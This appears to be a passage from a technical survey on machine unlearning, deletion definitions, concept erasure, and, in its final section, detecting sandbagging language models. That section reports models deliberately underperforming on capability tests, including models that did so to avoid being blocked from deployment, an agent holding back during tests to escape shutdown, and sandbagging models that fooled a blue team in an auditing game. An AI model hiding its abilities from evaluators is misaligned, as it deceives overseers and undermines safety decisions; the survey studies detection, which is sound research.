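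This happens because certified removal compares two distributions over all the random choices made in training, and its observer sees only the model released after the removal. In the game, the adversary can learn from the original model how those random choices turned out. Brimhall and colleagues explain their result similarly. An unlearned model can be within the certified distance of the retrained one but closer to the original than the retrained one is, and only someone who has the original can detect this.

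In the test of certified deep unlearning, the control model also contains none of the noise that the method adds, so a large amount of noise can itself identify the unlearned model. Sekhari and colleagues' definition avoids this by adding the same kind of noise to the retrained model. At the low end of the 10,000-fold range of noise that Brimhall and colleagues tested, ε may be so large that the certificate guarantees very little. The adversary's perfect record therefore doesn't refute the certificate.

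The game is still realistic when the original model has been public, because anyone may have kept a copy. Brimhall and colleagues accept that certified removal with a tight bound may be enough when no outsider has the original model.

### Audits that see only the released model

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test certificates under the conditions the certificates assume, with an auditor who never sees the original model. They divide a pool of examples into batches. In each run, they train a model on a random half of the batches and all the data outside the pool, then use the unlearning method to remove that half. The auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were used in training.

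If the method has a certificate with a given ε and δ = 0, the distributions for any two choices of batches differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), since both are close to retraining on the rest of the data. With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three, so a blind guess is right 5% of the time. If ε is 1, the best auditor is right at most 28% of the time. If an auditor is reliably right more often than that, ε must be greater than 1.

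On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, the audit found that ε was at least 81.5 for simply training further on the remaining data and at least 142.5 for the method that Brimhall and colleagues call certified deep unlearning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues explain that the method's proof requires a convex loss, which the network doesn't have. When the forget set came from mostly different classes than the remaining data, the lower bound for certified deep unlearning fell to 10.

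The ε of 142.5 is less alarming than it looks because it describes thousands of pictures taken together. Each batch was a single picture, and the auditor made guesses for the 3,000 of 4,500 pictures it was most confident about. By the paper's formula, that bound corresponds to about 71% correct guesses, which is a real leak but far from identifying every picture.

Methods with valid proofs did much better. For noisy fine-tuning, the audit's lower bound stayed near zero even when the developers' target ε was 100,000. This is weak evidence of safety, because with the six batches and 100 runs used to audit this method, even perfect guesses would have supported a bound of only about 3.2. On a simple convex problem with many more trials, the auditor could show that ε was at least 4.4 when the certificate allowed an ε of up to 20. An audit like this can expose a false certificate but can't replace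 a proof. The audit's main analysis also assumes that δ is zero, while the certificates it tests allow a small positive δ.

### What the weights cannot prove

The auditor in these experiments can run the unlearning method many times. But a user who asks a company to delete a photograph usually sees only the company's final model, and perhaps its records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither the model nor the records can prove that the company complied.

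The argument relies on the fact that training usually updates a model with the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In the earlier problem of fitting a single number by minimising squared error, the batch {1, 5} moves the number exactly as far as {2, 4}, because both have a mean of 3. A company that must delete the 5 could leave its model alone and edit the training log, replacing {1, 5} with {2, 4} wherever it occurs. An inspector who repeats each step in the edited log will get the recorded result.

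Thudi and colleagues say one dataset can *forge* another when such replacements exist for every possible training log, up to a small error per step. They prove this can happen in ordinary batch training under realistic conditions. Training logs are better evidence against someone who steals a finished model and claims to have trained it, because the thief would have to invent the whole log, while the company already has a genuine one and needs to alter only a few steps.

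Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not well defined by a model's parameters, because the same parameters can count as both learned and unlearned. This is a problem for definitions based on whether training without the deleted data could have produced a given model. The objection doesn't apply to certified removal, which, like pseudorandomness, concerns a distribution of outputs rather than any single output. But a user can't check a distribution by looking at one model, so they want an auditor to verify that the company ran the certified algorithm, possibly with cryptographic proofs that the computation was done correctly.

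They also object to definitions that let a company claim to have unlearned data without doing anything. Others accept such definitions because there is nothing to undo if someone's data made no difference to the model, as in the earlier example of a forget set with no effect.

### Deletions that expose other people

Even an honest company that retrains perfectly after a deletion request can harm people who made no request. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a published median. Suppose 23 people each contribute a number. Ten contribute 0, twelve contribute 1, and Bob contributes either 1/4 or 3/4. The median is the twelfth number in order of size, which is 1 whichever number Bob contributed. Alice, who contributed a 1, then asks for her data to be deleted. The company recomputes the median from the remaining 22 numbers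 and publishes the lower of the two middle ones, which is Bob's.

This differs from the earlier example of the means 5 and 3, where the comparison exposed the person who left. Someone who asks for deletion can weigh that risk, but Bob had no say in Alice's request.

One could blame the median, since an exact median always reveals somebody's number. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that the problem also arises for a task that is safe without deletions. In their theorem, there is a task with two properties:

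- An algorithm can perform it once with differential privacy, with ε and δ that approach zero as the dataset grows.
- If the algorithm performs it again accurately after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

The number of records the attacker needs has to grow with the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as we like. With the stricter δ that practitioners usually want, this number has to grow faster than log(1/δ)/ε², which is only about 28 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹².

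The task in the proof is to answer a list of questions of the form "how many records have this property?" The questions are divided into groups, and the algorithm answers only one group at a time, chosen by the approximate number of blank records in the dataset. Answering one group with noise is private. But the attacker owns the blank records, and each time it deletes some of them, the algorithm has to answer the next group. If there are a million questions in groups of 10,000, the attacker has all the answers after 100 groups. Earlier work had shown that this many answers are enough to reconstruct the data unless they are very noisy.

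Nobody would design a real service this way, but the same thing can happen with an ordinary method. Cohen and colleagues simulated a program that divides numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. Deleting a large number sometimes moves exactly one other number from the lower cluster to the upper one, and the attacker can then calculate the number that moved from the change in the averages.

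Their remedy is a definition by simulation. Let A(D) be the first output on dataset D, and let A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ) be the output after the deletion of y₁ to yᵢ. The algorithm is *k-undeleted-safe* if there is a simulator Sim such that, for every dataset of a given size and every sequence of up to k deletions,

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ)).

The simulator receives only the first output and the deleted records, so the later outputs reveal nothing more about the people whose records remain. The sign ≈ can mean statistical, computational or (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, and stronger versions of the definition let the attacker choose deletions based on earlier outputs.

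An exact sum satisfies this definition because the simulator can subtract the deleted numbers itself. The median does not, because the simulator would have to guess Bob's number. A company can also publish a sum with differentially private noise once and then subtract each deleted number exactly. The original noise still protects the people who remain, so the company doesn't need to add more.

However, an algorithm that publishes one result and ignores every deletion request also satisfies the definition. Such an algorithm protects Bob but does nothing for Alice, so the definition can supplement a guarantee of removal but can't replace one. As in secure computation, the definition also doesn't cover what the first output reveals.

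### What a bulletin board has to forget

The retrained model is an ideal for a program that learns from a fixed dataset. Many services that must delete data also pass it between people, and the right ideal for them is less obvious. For example, suppose Alice posts a message on a public bulletin board, Bob reads it and perhaps copies it, and Alice then asks the board to delete everything she posted.

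*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compares three definitions of deletion. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan proposed the first in 2020, and the paper calls it *deletion-as-confidentiality*. Godin and Lamontagne proposed a weaker version, *simulatable deletion*, in 2021. Cohen, Smith and colleagues propose the third, *deletion-as-control*.

| Definition | Requirement after Alice's deletion | Result for the bulletin board |
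|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-confidentiality | The board's memory and everything others saw are distributed as if Alice had never used the board | No working board can meet it, because Bob may have read the post |
| Simulatable deletion | A simulator can produce the board's memory from what others saw | The board may keep any post that someone has read |
| Deletion-as-control | The board's memory has a plausible explanation that involves only other people's messages | The board must delete Alice's posts but may keep Bob's copy |

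Deletion-as-confidentiality is closest to the usual cryptographic definition, and it suits private file storage, where nobody else should see Alice's files. It is far too strict for a bulletin board, because the board could not show Alice's post to anyone, even if she never deleted it.

Deletion-as-control makes a more unusual comparison, between two runs of the same service. The first is the real run, with Alice, everyone else and a string of random bits R. It lasts until Alice deletes her data, and it leaves a record of everyone else's messages and the service's final memory. A simulator then chooses new random bits R′, and the service runs again with R′, the same messages from everyone else, and no Alice. The service meets the definition if R′ is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from R and the two runs end with the same memory with probability at least 1 − δ. Bob's copy survives because the second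 run replays his message word for word, even though he could not have written it without Alice.

The board also has to store its posts so that their arrangement reveals only which posts are there now. Many databases mark a deleted entry's place instead of closing the gap, which shows that something was removed.

In machine learning, deletion-as-control is very different from retraining. A developer who trains a model with differential privacy, deletes the dataset and then ignores all deletion requests meets the definition, because no single person had much influence on the model. If everyone in the dataset asked for deletion, retraining on what is left would give a useless model, but the private model would work as well as before.

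Cohen, Smith and colleagues defend defining the guarantee for each user separately because privacy law gives the right of erasure to individuals. They agree that this is the wrong guarantee when a company collected the data improperly. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order to the photo-storage company was meant to take away what the company had gained from its users' data, and a small ε for each user would not have done that. Cohen, Smith and colleagues also have only limited results on how the guarantee composes when several services run together.

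### Knowledge that survives retraining

Developers of language models also often use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. They collect some texts on the subject as the forget set and try to make the model ignorant of the subject. But a model retrained without those texts may still learn the same things from other texts.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. They use *untraining* for removing the influence of particular examples, as certified removal does, and reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without S_full, the set of all training examples that show the behaviour.

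Untraining and unlearning can require very different changes to a model. Suppose a model has learned to recognise cats from 10,000 photographs, and the forget set contains ten ordinary ones. A model retrained on the other 9,990 recognises cats just as well, so untraining the ten should change almost nothing. Unlearning cats should make the model fail on all 10,000 photographs and on new ones.

A method designed for untraining can fail badly at unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on removing corrupted training data. In these experiments, methods that worked when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it contained only some. Another group found that language models trained not to produce certain sentences produced paraphrases of them instead. Membership inference is also a poor test of unlearning, because a model can show no sign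 of having trained on the texts in the forget set and still contain all the information in them.

The larger reference set also has to exist, but nobody can list every text that teaches something about weapons, and a few examples don't determine the rest. Brimhall and colleagues point out that deleting every text with the word "weapon" would not be enough. Many researchers also work with language models whose training data they have never seen, so they don't know whether it included the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours that come from a definite part of the data. This excludes edge detection, for example, because so many different pictures teach it that there is no sensible model trained without them. Another 2026 paper, by Yoon and colleagues, which Triantafillou and colleagues mention, distinguishes deleting specified data from controlling behaviour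 according to a policy.

Even if a developer could remove all of S_full, a capable model might infer the removed information from the remaining data. For example, a model that has learned enough chemistry from harmless textbooks may be able to work out a dangerous reaction, but if the developer removes the textbooks too, the model loses chemistry. A better unlearning algorithm would not fix this limit of the ideal, because an algorithm that matched the retrained model perfectly would reproduce whatever that model could infer.

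Developers can build such an ideal to see how it behaves. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By this measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models that were trained ordinarily and then treated with earlier methods.

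This is good evidence that leaving data out has an effect that suppressing knowledge afterwards does not. But the filtered models could still read and reason about the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A model indistinguishable from these would have the same weakness, so a developer who achieved perfect unlearning would still have to control which documents the model can access.

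## Which observer must be unable to find a removed concept

Removing a subject from a model by retraining requires identifying the data the model learned it from, which is often impossible. *Concept removal*, also called concept erasure, edits the model's internal representations instead. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, and a probe can often read facts about the input from those numbers, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Concept removal changes the numbers so that probes can no longer do this. An employer might use it to keep gender out of a program that screens job applications, and researchers use it to find out which facts a model relies on.

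Concept removal compares representations of inputs that have an attribute with representations of inputs that lack it, much as the chosen-plaintext game compares encryptions of two messages. This comparison doesn't need a retrained model. The main dispute is over which observers must be unable to tell the two sets of representations apart.

### Linear guardedness

The weakest observer in common use is a linear predictor, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. A representation *linearly guards* a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss on the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, but the error rate is not.

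Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a representation linearly guards a concept exactly when the representation has the same mean in every class.

Suppose all the classes have the same mean, and take any linear predictor. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for each class equals its prediction at the shared mean. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on each class is at least the loss of that average prediction. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant that always outputs its prediction at the shared mean.

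Now suppose the two classes have different means, μ₀ and μ₁, and let p be the share of the data in the class with mean μ₁. Under logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights at the best constant guess is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁). This isn't zero, so a small change in the weights gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the best constant guess.

Many edits make the class means equal, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit of the form Px + b that does so with the smallest average squared change. For a concept with two classes, it simplifies to

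r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation, and δ is the difference between the class means.

Suppose a representation has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only the first feature has different means in the two classes. Setting that feature to zero would remove the difference, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with 0.8 times the second feature, which is the best linear prediction of the first feature from the second. This prediction has the same mean in both classes because the second feature does, and the average squared change is 0.36.

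Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to short biographies as represented by BERT, an early language model. Logistic regression could then predict a person's gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What a linear observer misses

Suppose a representation is a single number x, and there are two equally likely classes. In class A, x is −1 half the time and +1 half the time, while in class B it is always 0. The mean of x is 0 in both classes, so x linearly guards the class. With squared error, for instance, giving x a weight of w in a linear predictor adds w²/2 to the expected loss, so the best weight is 0.

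But a rule that answers "A" whenever x is above 0.5 is right for half of class A and all of class B, or 75% of the time. Most people would call this rule a linear classifier. Its accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, because a convex loss also depends on how far wrong each prediction is. If we treat x − 0.5 as the log-odds of class A, the average logistic loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess of 50%. The confident mistakes at x = −1 raise the average loss more than the correct answers lower it.

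An observer who squares x always identifies the class, because x² is 1 in class A and 0 in class B. The same representation therefore hides the class completely, gives an advantage of 1/4, or gives the maximum advantage of 1/2, depending on the observer and the scoring rule.

### Hiding the concept from every observer

The strongest requirement is that the edited representation Y be statistically independent of the concept C. Y then has the same distribution for every value of C, so no observer, with any amount of computing power, has an advantage in guessing C from Y. Equivalently, I(Y; C) = 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. A constant Y meets this requirement but keeps nothing of the original representation X, so we also need to know how much of X an independent Y can keep.

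*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the limit as H(X|C), the uncertainty about X that remains once we know C. Because Y is computed from X alone,

I(Y; X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X|C).

The first term on the right is zero, and the second can't exceed H(X|C). Y reaches the limit if Y and C together determine X. Suppose X has 1,024 equally likely values, so it carries 10 bits, and C is a yes-or-no attribute that splits them evenly. Y can then keep at most 9 bits, and an edit that keeps 9.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about C. These bounds assume a finite number of possible representations, and for some data no edit reaches them.

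Losing one bit in ten may make the rest useless for the task. Suppose X records only gender and profession. Half of the people are men, of whom 90% are engineers and 10% are nurses, and the proportions are reversed for women. If Y is independent of gender, any prediction of profession from Y must label the same share q of men and women as engineers. It is wrong for at least |0.9 − q| of the men and |q − 0.1| of the women, which averages at least 40%. No edit that makes Y independent of gender can therefore allow more than 60% accuracy, whereas predictions from X can be 100% accurate.

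One Y that reaches the information limit records only whether someone's profession is the usual one for their gender. Y is "usual" for 90% of men and 90% of women, so it reveals nothing about gender. Y and gender together determine the profession, but Y alone doesn't help predict it, because half of the people marked "usual" are engineers and half are nurses.

Independence is also stricter than the usual standard in cryptography. A representation that contained a public-key encryption of someone's gender would depend on gender, but no efficient observer could exploit that dependence. Belrose and colleagues mention the possibility of such encodings and conjecture that preventing every nonlinear observer from finding a concept is infeasible without damaging the representation, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

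### Nonlinear erasure and its attackers

Some earlier methods apply a fixed nonlinear function to the representation and then remove the concept linearly, which leaves the concept exposed to observers who apply a different function. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) instead minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC combines the squared covariances between many smooth functions of the representation and functions of the concept. With a suitable family of functions, it is zero only if the two are independent. In the one-number example, a bump-shaped function that peaks at x = 0 covaries with the class, so HSIC is positive even though the class means agree.

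Their method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps. It trains a small network to reduce the HSIC between the representation and the concept while keeping the representation strongly dependent on the original. It then recombines the network's outputs, using only combinations that don't covary with the concept, so that the next round can preserve the remaining information more easily. Both steps can also use task labels, such as people's professions, if the developer has them.

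Akbari and colleagues used ten attackers, made up of three training runs of a neural network with two hidden layers and seven settings of a nonlinear support vector machine, and reported the accuracy of the best one. The baseline was the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. On representations of biographies and tweets, the best earlier methods left attackers 8 to 14 percentage points above that baseline, while Obliviator brought them close to it.

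Removing a concept reduced task accuracy more when the concept was closely tied to the task. In one test, the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, while attackers tried to tell whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, the dataset's proxy for race. Reducing attackers to 55% accuracy lowered task accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5% when dialect and mood were unrelated in the data. It lowered task accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8% when 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets were in the other.

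Akbari and colleagues also found that an attacker can fail to recover a concept that is still in the representation. When they tried a deeper network without the alternating steps, neural-network attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine after the researchers compressed the representation into fewer dimensions, so they had failed only because the original form was hard to learn from. A closed-form guarantee for nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

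Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a way to check that the edit removes nothing else. They train an encoder to turn X into Y, and a decoder to rebuild X from Y and C. The training loss is the squared error of the rebuilt X plus a multiple of the HSIC between Y and C, a measure of their dependence. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Y is independent of C, then Y keeps H(X|C) bits of information about X, the most that any representation independent of C can keep.

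The theorem assumes independence, which training on finite data doesn't guarantee. It also doesn't ensure that Y is useful by itself. The "usual profession" marker meets both of the theorem's conditions, because gender and the marker together determine the profession.

In experiments, the method kept more useful information than Obliviator at similar levels of leakage. The attackers were neural networks with five hidden layers, and Simai and colleagues report the strongest of three training runs. The table gives approximate results for biographies. Before erasure, probes identify gender more than 99% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". The last column covers Obliviator with and without profession labels.

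| Language model | Attackers' accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Akbari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The choice of attacker mattered here too. On one set of tweets, where chance was 50.1%, a neural network recovered the dialect with 52.9% accuracy, but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

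Simai and colleagues also tested for independence without training an attacker. They compared the HSIC on held-out tweets with its values after shuffling the dialect labels 500 times, using a test that wrongly reports dependence 5% of the time. On that dataset, none of 20 tests found dependence with 1,000 tweets per test, but 13 of 20 did with 5,000. An observer with enough data can therefore detect the small remaining leak.

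### Observers who know something else

Even perfect independence protects only against an observer who sees nothing but the edited representation. An observer can't infer gender from the marker "usual" alone, but one who also knows that the person is an engineer can, in this example, infer with certainty that he is a man.

An edited representation, like a published table, has to be useful to the people who receive it, and those people may also be the attackers.

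*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies this problem with chest X-rays. A hospital shares representations of its images so that others can detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Chest tubes and pneumothorax are closely linked. In a dataset of 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

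Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess fairly well whether a patient has a tube. If we rank patients by diagnosis alone, a random patient with a tube comes above a random patient without one 89% of the time, counting ties as half. This probability is the *AUROC*, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. *Conditional leakage* is what the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

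If the task and the concept are associated, removing the concept linearly from the whole population conflicts with preventing conditional leakage. The example of engineers and nurses shows why. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for engineers and 0 for nurses, regardless of gender. It then averages 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women, so it doesn't linearly guard gender. We can equalise the averages by adding 0.8 to every woman's score:

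| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1 | 1.8 |
| Nurses | 0 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Anyone who knows the profession can now infer gender from the score. The score is also less useful for the task, because female nurses score nearly as high as male engineers. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for every linear score that remains informative about the task.

They also derive a formula for how much equalising the averages lowers the AUROC when scores follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose a score originally has an AUROC of 0.9 for pneumothorax. With the hospital's proportions, equalising the averages lowers the AUROC to about 0.62 for pairs in which one patient has both a pneumothorax and a tube and the other has neither. These pairs are common enough to lower the overall AUROC to about 0.79.

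In the experiments, the attackers were logistic regression and small neural networks, some of which also received the diagnosis. After LEACE, attackers without the diagnosis did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. This result would pass a common privacy audit, yet attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, all four image models showed conditional leakage after LEACE.

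As a remedy, He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which equalises the means only among patients with the same diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy on pneumothorax that linear probes had lost under LEACE, and conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. By design, the representation can still reveal whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube, so the ideal is now an observer who knows the diagnosis instead of one who knows nothing. Like LEACE, TC-LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to compute the edit, and its guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear attackers.

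### Reading, using and producing a concept

A failed probe supports the claim that nobody can read a concept from one layer. Developers often want to claim more, for example that the model doesn't use the concept or can't produce it.

A concept can be easy to read with a linear probe from a layer where the model hardly uses it, and the reverse can also happen. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. Linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers, but erasure did the most damage in layer 11 of 12.

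Conversely, a classifier can still treat groups differently after linear erasure. In the test on biographies, erasure reduced the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalises average scores, which doesn't ensure equal error rates.

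To test whether a whole model uses parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues erased them from the input to every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They computed each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones, because changing one layer changes the input to the next. In LLaMA-7B, the average loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older erasure method that makes cruder edits raised the loss to 3.24. The model uses parts of speech, but the size of the effect partly reflects damage to other information.

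A model's output can also stop reflecting a concept that is still easy to read from its internal state. Simai and colleagues edited the final internal state of Llama-2-7B to make its next word fit the opposite gender. With three existing methods, the model favoured words for the new gender 81% to 93% of the time. A newly trained probe could still identify the original gender from the edited state 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. The probe may have improved because the two genders received different edits. A developer who wants a model to ignore signs that it is being tested would therefore need evidence from its behaviour as well as from probes.

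Showing that a model can't produce a concept is harder still. Simai and colleagues' decoder can put either gender back into an erased representation, and probes then identified the chosen gender more than 99% of the time. The erasure had removed information about a particular person's gender but not the ability to express gender. Someone can also supply a missing fact in the prompt, as researchers did with the models trained without texts on biological threats.

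### Observers that can process what they see

Unlike linear predictors, cryptography's efficient adversaries form a class that is *closed* under efficient processing. If an adversary runs one efficient algorithm on the output of another, the combination is still efficient. So if no efficient algorithm can tell two distributions apart, processing the samples efficiently first can't help, just as post-processing can't weaken differential privacy.

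Linear predictors are closed only under linear processing. In the one-number example, the next layer of a network might contain two standard units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their sum is 1 in class A and 0 in class B, so a linear predictor on this layer can always be right, although no linear predictor on the previous layer could do better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues note a similar problem with classifiers in sequence, where a second classifier can recover erased information from the probabilities that a logistic regression outputs.

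Limiting attackers to neural networks of a fixed depth leaves the same gap, because a large model may apply dozens more layers to an edited representation. Those layers can also use information from words that the edit didn't change. In their tests on generated text, Simai and colleagues edited the final layer because later layers had used such information to partly undo edits made at earlier layers.

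An observer who knows the edit may be able to reverse it. In another of their tests, probes classified prompts as toxic or non-toxic from the model's edited state. When the edit was made with an existing method called MiMiC, the probes were right 71% of the time. After the researchers inverted the edit, new probes were right 85% of the time, close to the 87% for unedited states. An invertible edit removes no information, so any protection it gives depends on the observers' limits.

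Linear guardedness can still be useful for a particular trained model. Interpretability research suggests that networks often store concepts linearly. The layers after the edit are also a fixed function, so they recover an erased concept only if that function happens to extract it from the information that remains. This argument is weaker if training continues after the edit. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

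If a representation is fully independent of a concept, no further processing can recover the concept from it, but enforcing independence can destroy the information that made the representation useful. A weaker requirement is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish representations that differ in the concept. This would still hold after any efficient processing, and meeting it might remove less useful information. However, nobody has shown that violating it for the representations of trained networks would require solving a computationally hard problem, so for now developers can only test it against particular attackers.

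## Whether a model hiding its ability can be told from a weak one

Developers and governments test whether a model can help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computers, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined *sandbagging* as deliberate underperformance on a test of ability, and showed that language models can do badly on chosen tests while keeping their general ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer or the model itself must have caused the poor performance, and that the model must be meaningfully more capable than its score indicates.

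A developer might want its model to score low to avoid regulation, but a model can also deliberately score low without being told to. In an earlier experiment that Tice and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed after reading a note that a high score would prevent their deployment.

### The same model trying its best

The natural reference object is the same model trying its best. If a model's answers were indistinguishable from those it would give at full effort, it would be hiding nothing. But a tester who had that reference would already know what the model can do. There is also no known method for producing a model's full effort, whereas developers know how to build the retrained model that serves as the reference for unlearning.

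The tester is also the distinguisher here, so success means telling the two cases apart. We can write detection as a game:

1. A referee has an honest weak model and a stronger model that scores equally low because it is hiding ability. The referee can prove this, for example with a secret cue that restores the stronger model's performance.
2. The referee tosses a coin and gives the tester one of the two models.
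3. The tester examines it, with whatever access the rules allow, and says whether it is hiding ability.

A certificate for a detection method would have to cover every model in some stated class. The method should flag any model that hides more than a given amount of ability with probability at least 1 − α, and any honest model with probability at most β. The limit on false positives matters because sandbagging may be rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are sandbagging, and α and β are both 10%. The method flags 9 of the 10 sandbagging models and 99 of the 990 honest ones, so about 92% of the flagged models are honest.

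With black-box access, no method can be guaranteed to tell every model that hides its ability from a weak one, because a stronger model might answer every test question exactly as a weak one would. Such a guarantee therefore needs either an assumption about how models hide their ability or access to more than their outputs.

### When the tester knows the strategy

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the tester knows the agent's goal and can calculate its best strategy. The agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability. In each, it chooses one of five actions, and its response earns between 0 points ("totally safe") and 90 points ("extremely dangerous"). The agent's goal is to collect points, but if its total reaches a threshold, the tester shuts it down and it loses everything. Otherwise, the tester releases it for a further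 period without supervision. Its best strategy is usually to hold back during the tests and collect points afterwards.

The tester sees only the scores and calculates

Pr[scores | incompetent agent] / Pr[scores | agent using the best hiding strategy].

The incompetent agent always takes the safest action. If the likelihood ratio is above some cut-off, the tester concludes that the agent is incompetent. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no other test of the same scores does better at a given error rate.

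With a threshold of 500 points, this test distinguished the two agents almost perfectly, even when the agent could expect 10²⁰⁰ rounds of freedom. With a threshold of 100 points and 100 rounds of freedom, it was almost useless. At that threshold, an agent can give at most one extremely dangerous response without failing, so it behaves almost exactly like an incompetent one. The 100-point threshold is also too strict to be practical, because even the safest action earns 2.4 points on average, or 120 over 50 tests, so an incompetent agent would fail more than half the time.

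Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents from learning how strict a test is or how long they would be free afterwards. They acknowledge that an agent expecting this statistical test could choose a different strategy to defeat it. Testers of real models also don't have a precise description of how an honestly incompetent model behaves to use in the ratio.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and two partner organisations played the detection game with language models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests, covering reasoning, coding, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar hid its ability on most of the tests, and Oak only on hacking. A secret cue raised both models' scores by at least 10 percentage points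 on at least one test, which showed that they had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to distract the testers.

A blue team of similar size had to find the two sandbagging models. It had 160 person-hours to examine all the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could also fine-tune them. It could compare each model with a small model it knew to be honest. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every honest one, with evidence that the referee found clear.

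| Model | What it was doing | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hiding ability on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hiding ability on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, looked larger than it was | 95% | 95% |

The blue team lost both rounds, getting one model right in the first and two in the second. After the first round, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. The team's probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules gave it a reason to choose extreme ones.

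The study covered ten methods, some of which the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers. The black-box methods did worst. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, so the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. The honest models looked more suspicious than Cedar, and an automated reviewer took Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as a sign that it was aiming for 50%. The blue team also tried many prompts to bring out hidden ability, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses.

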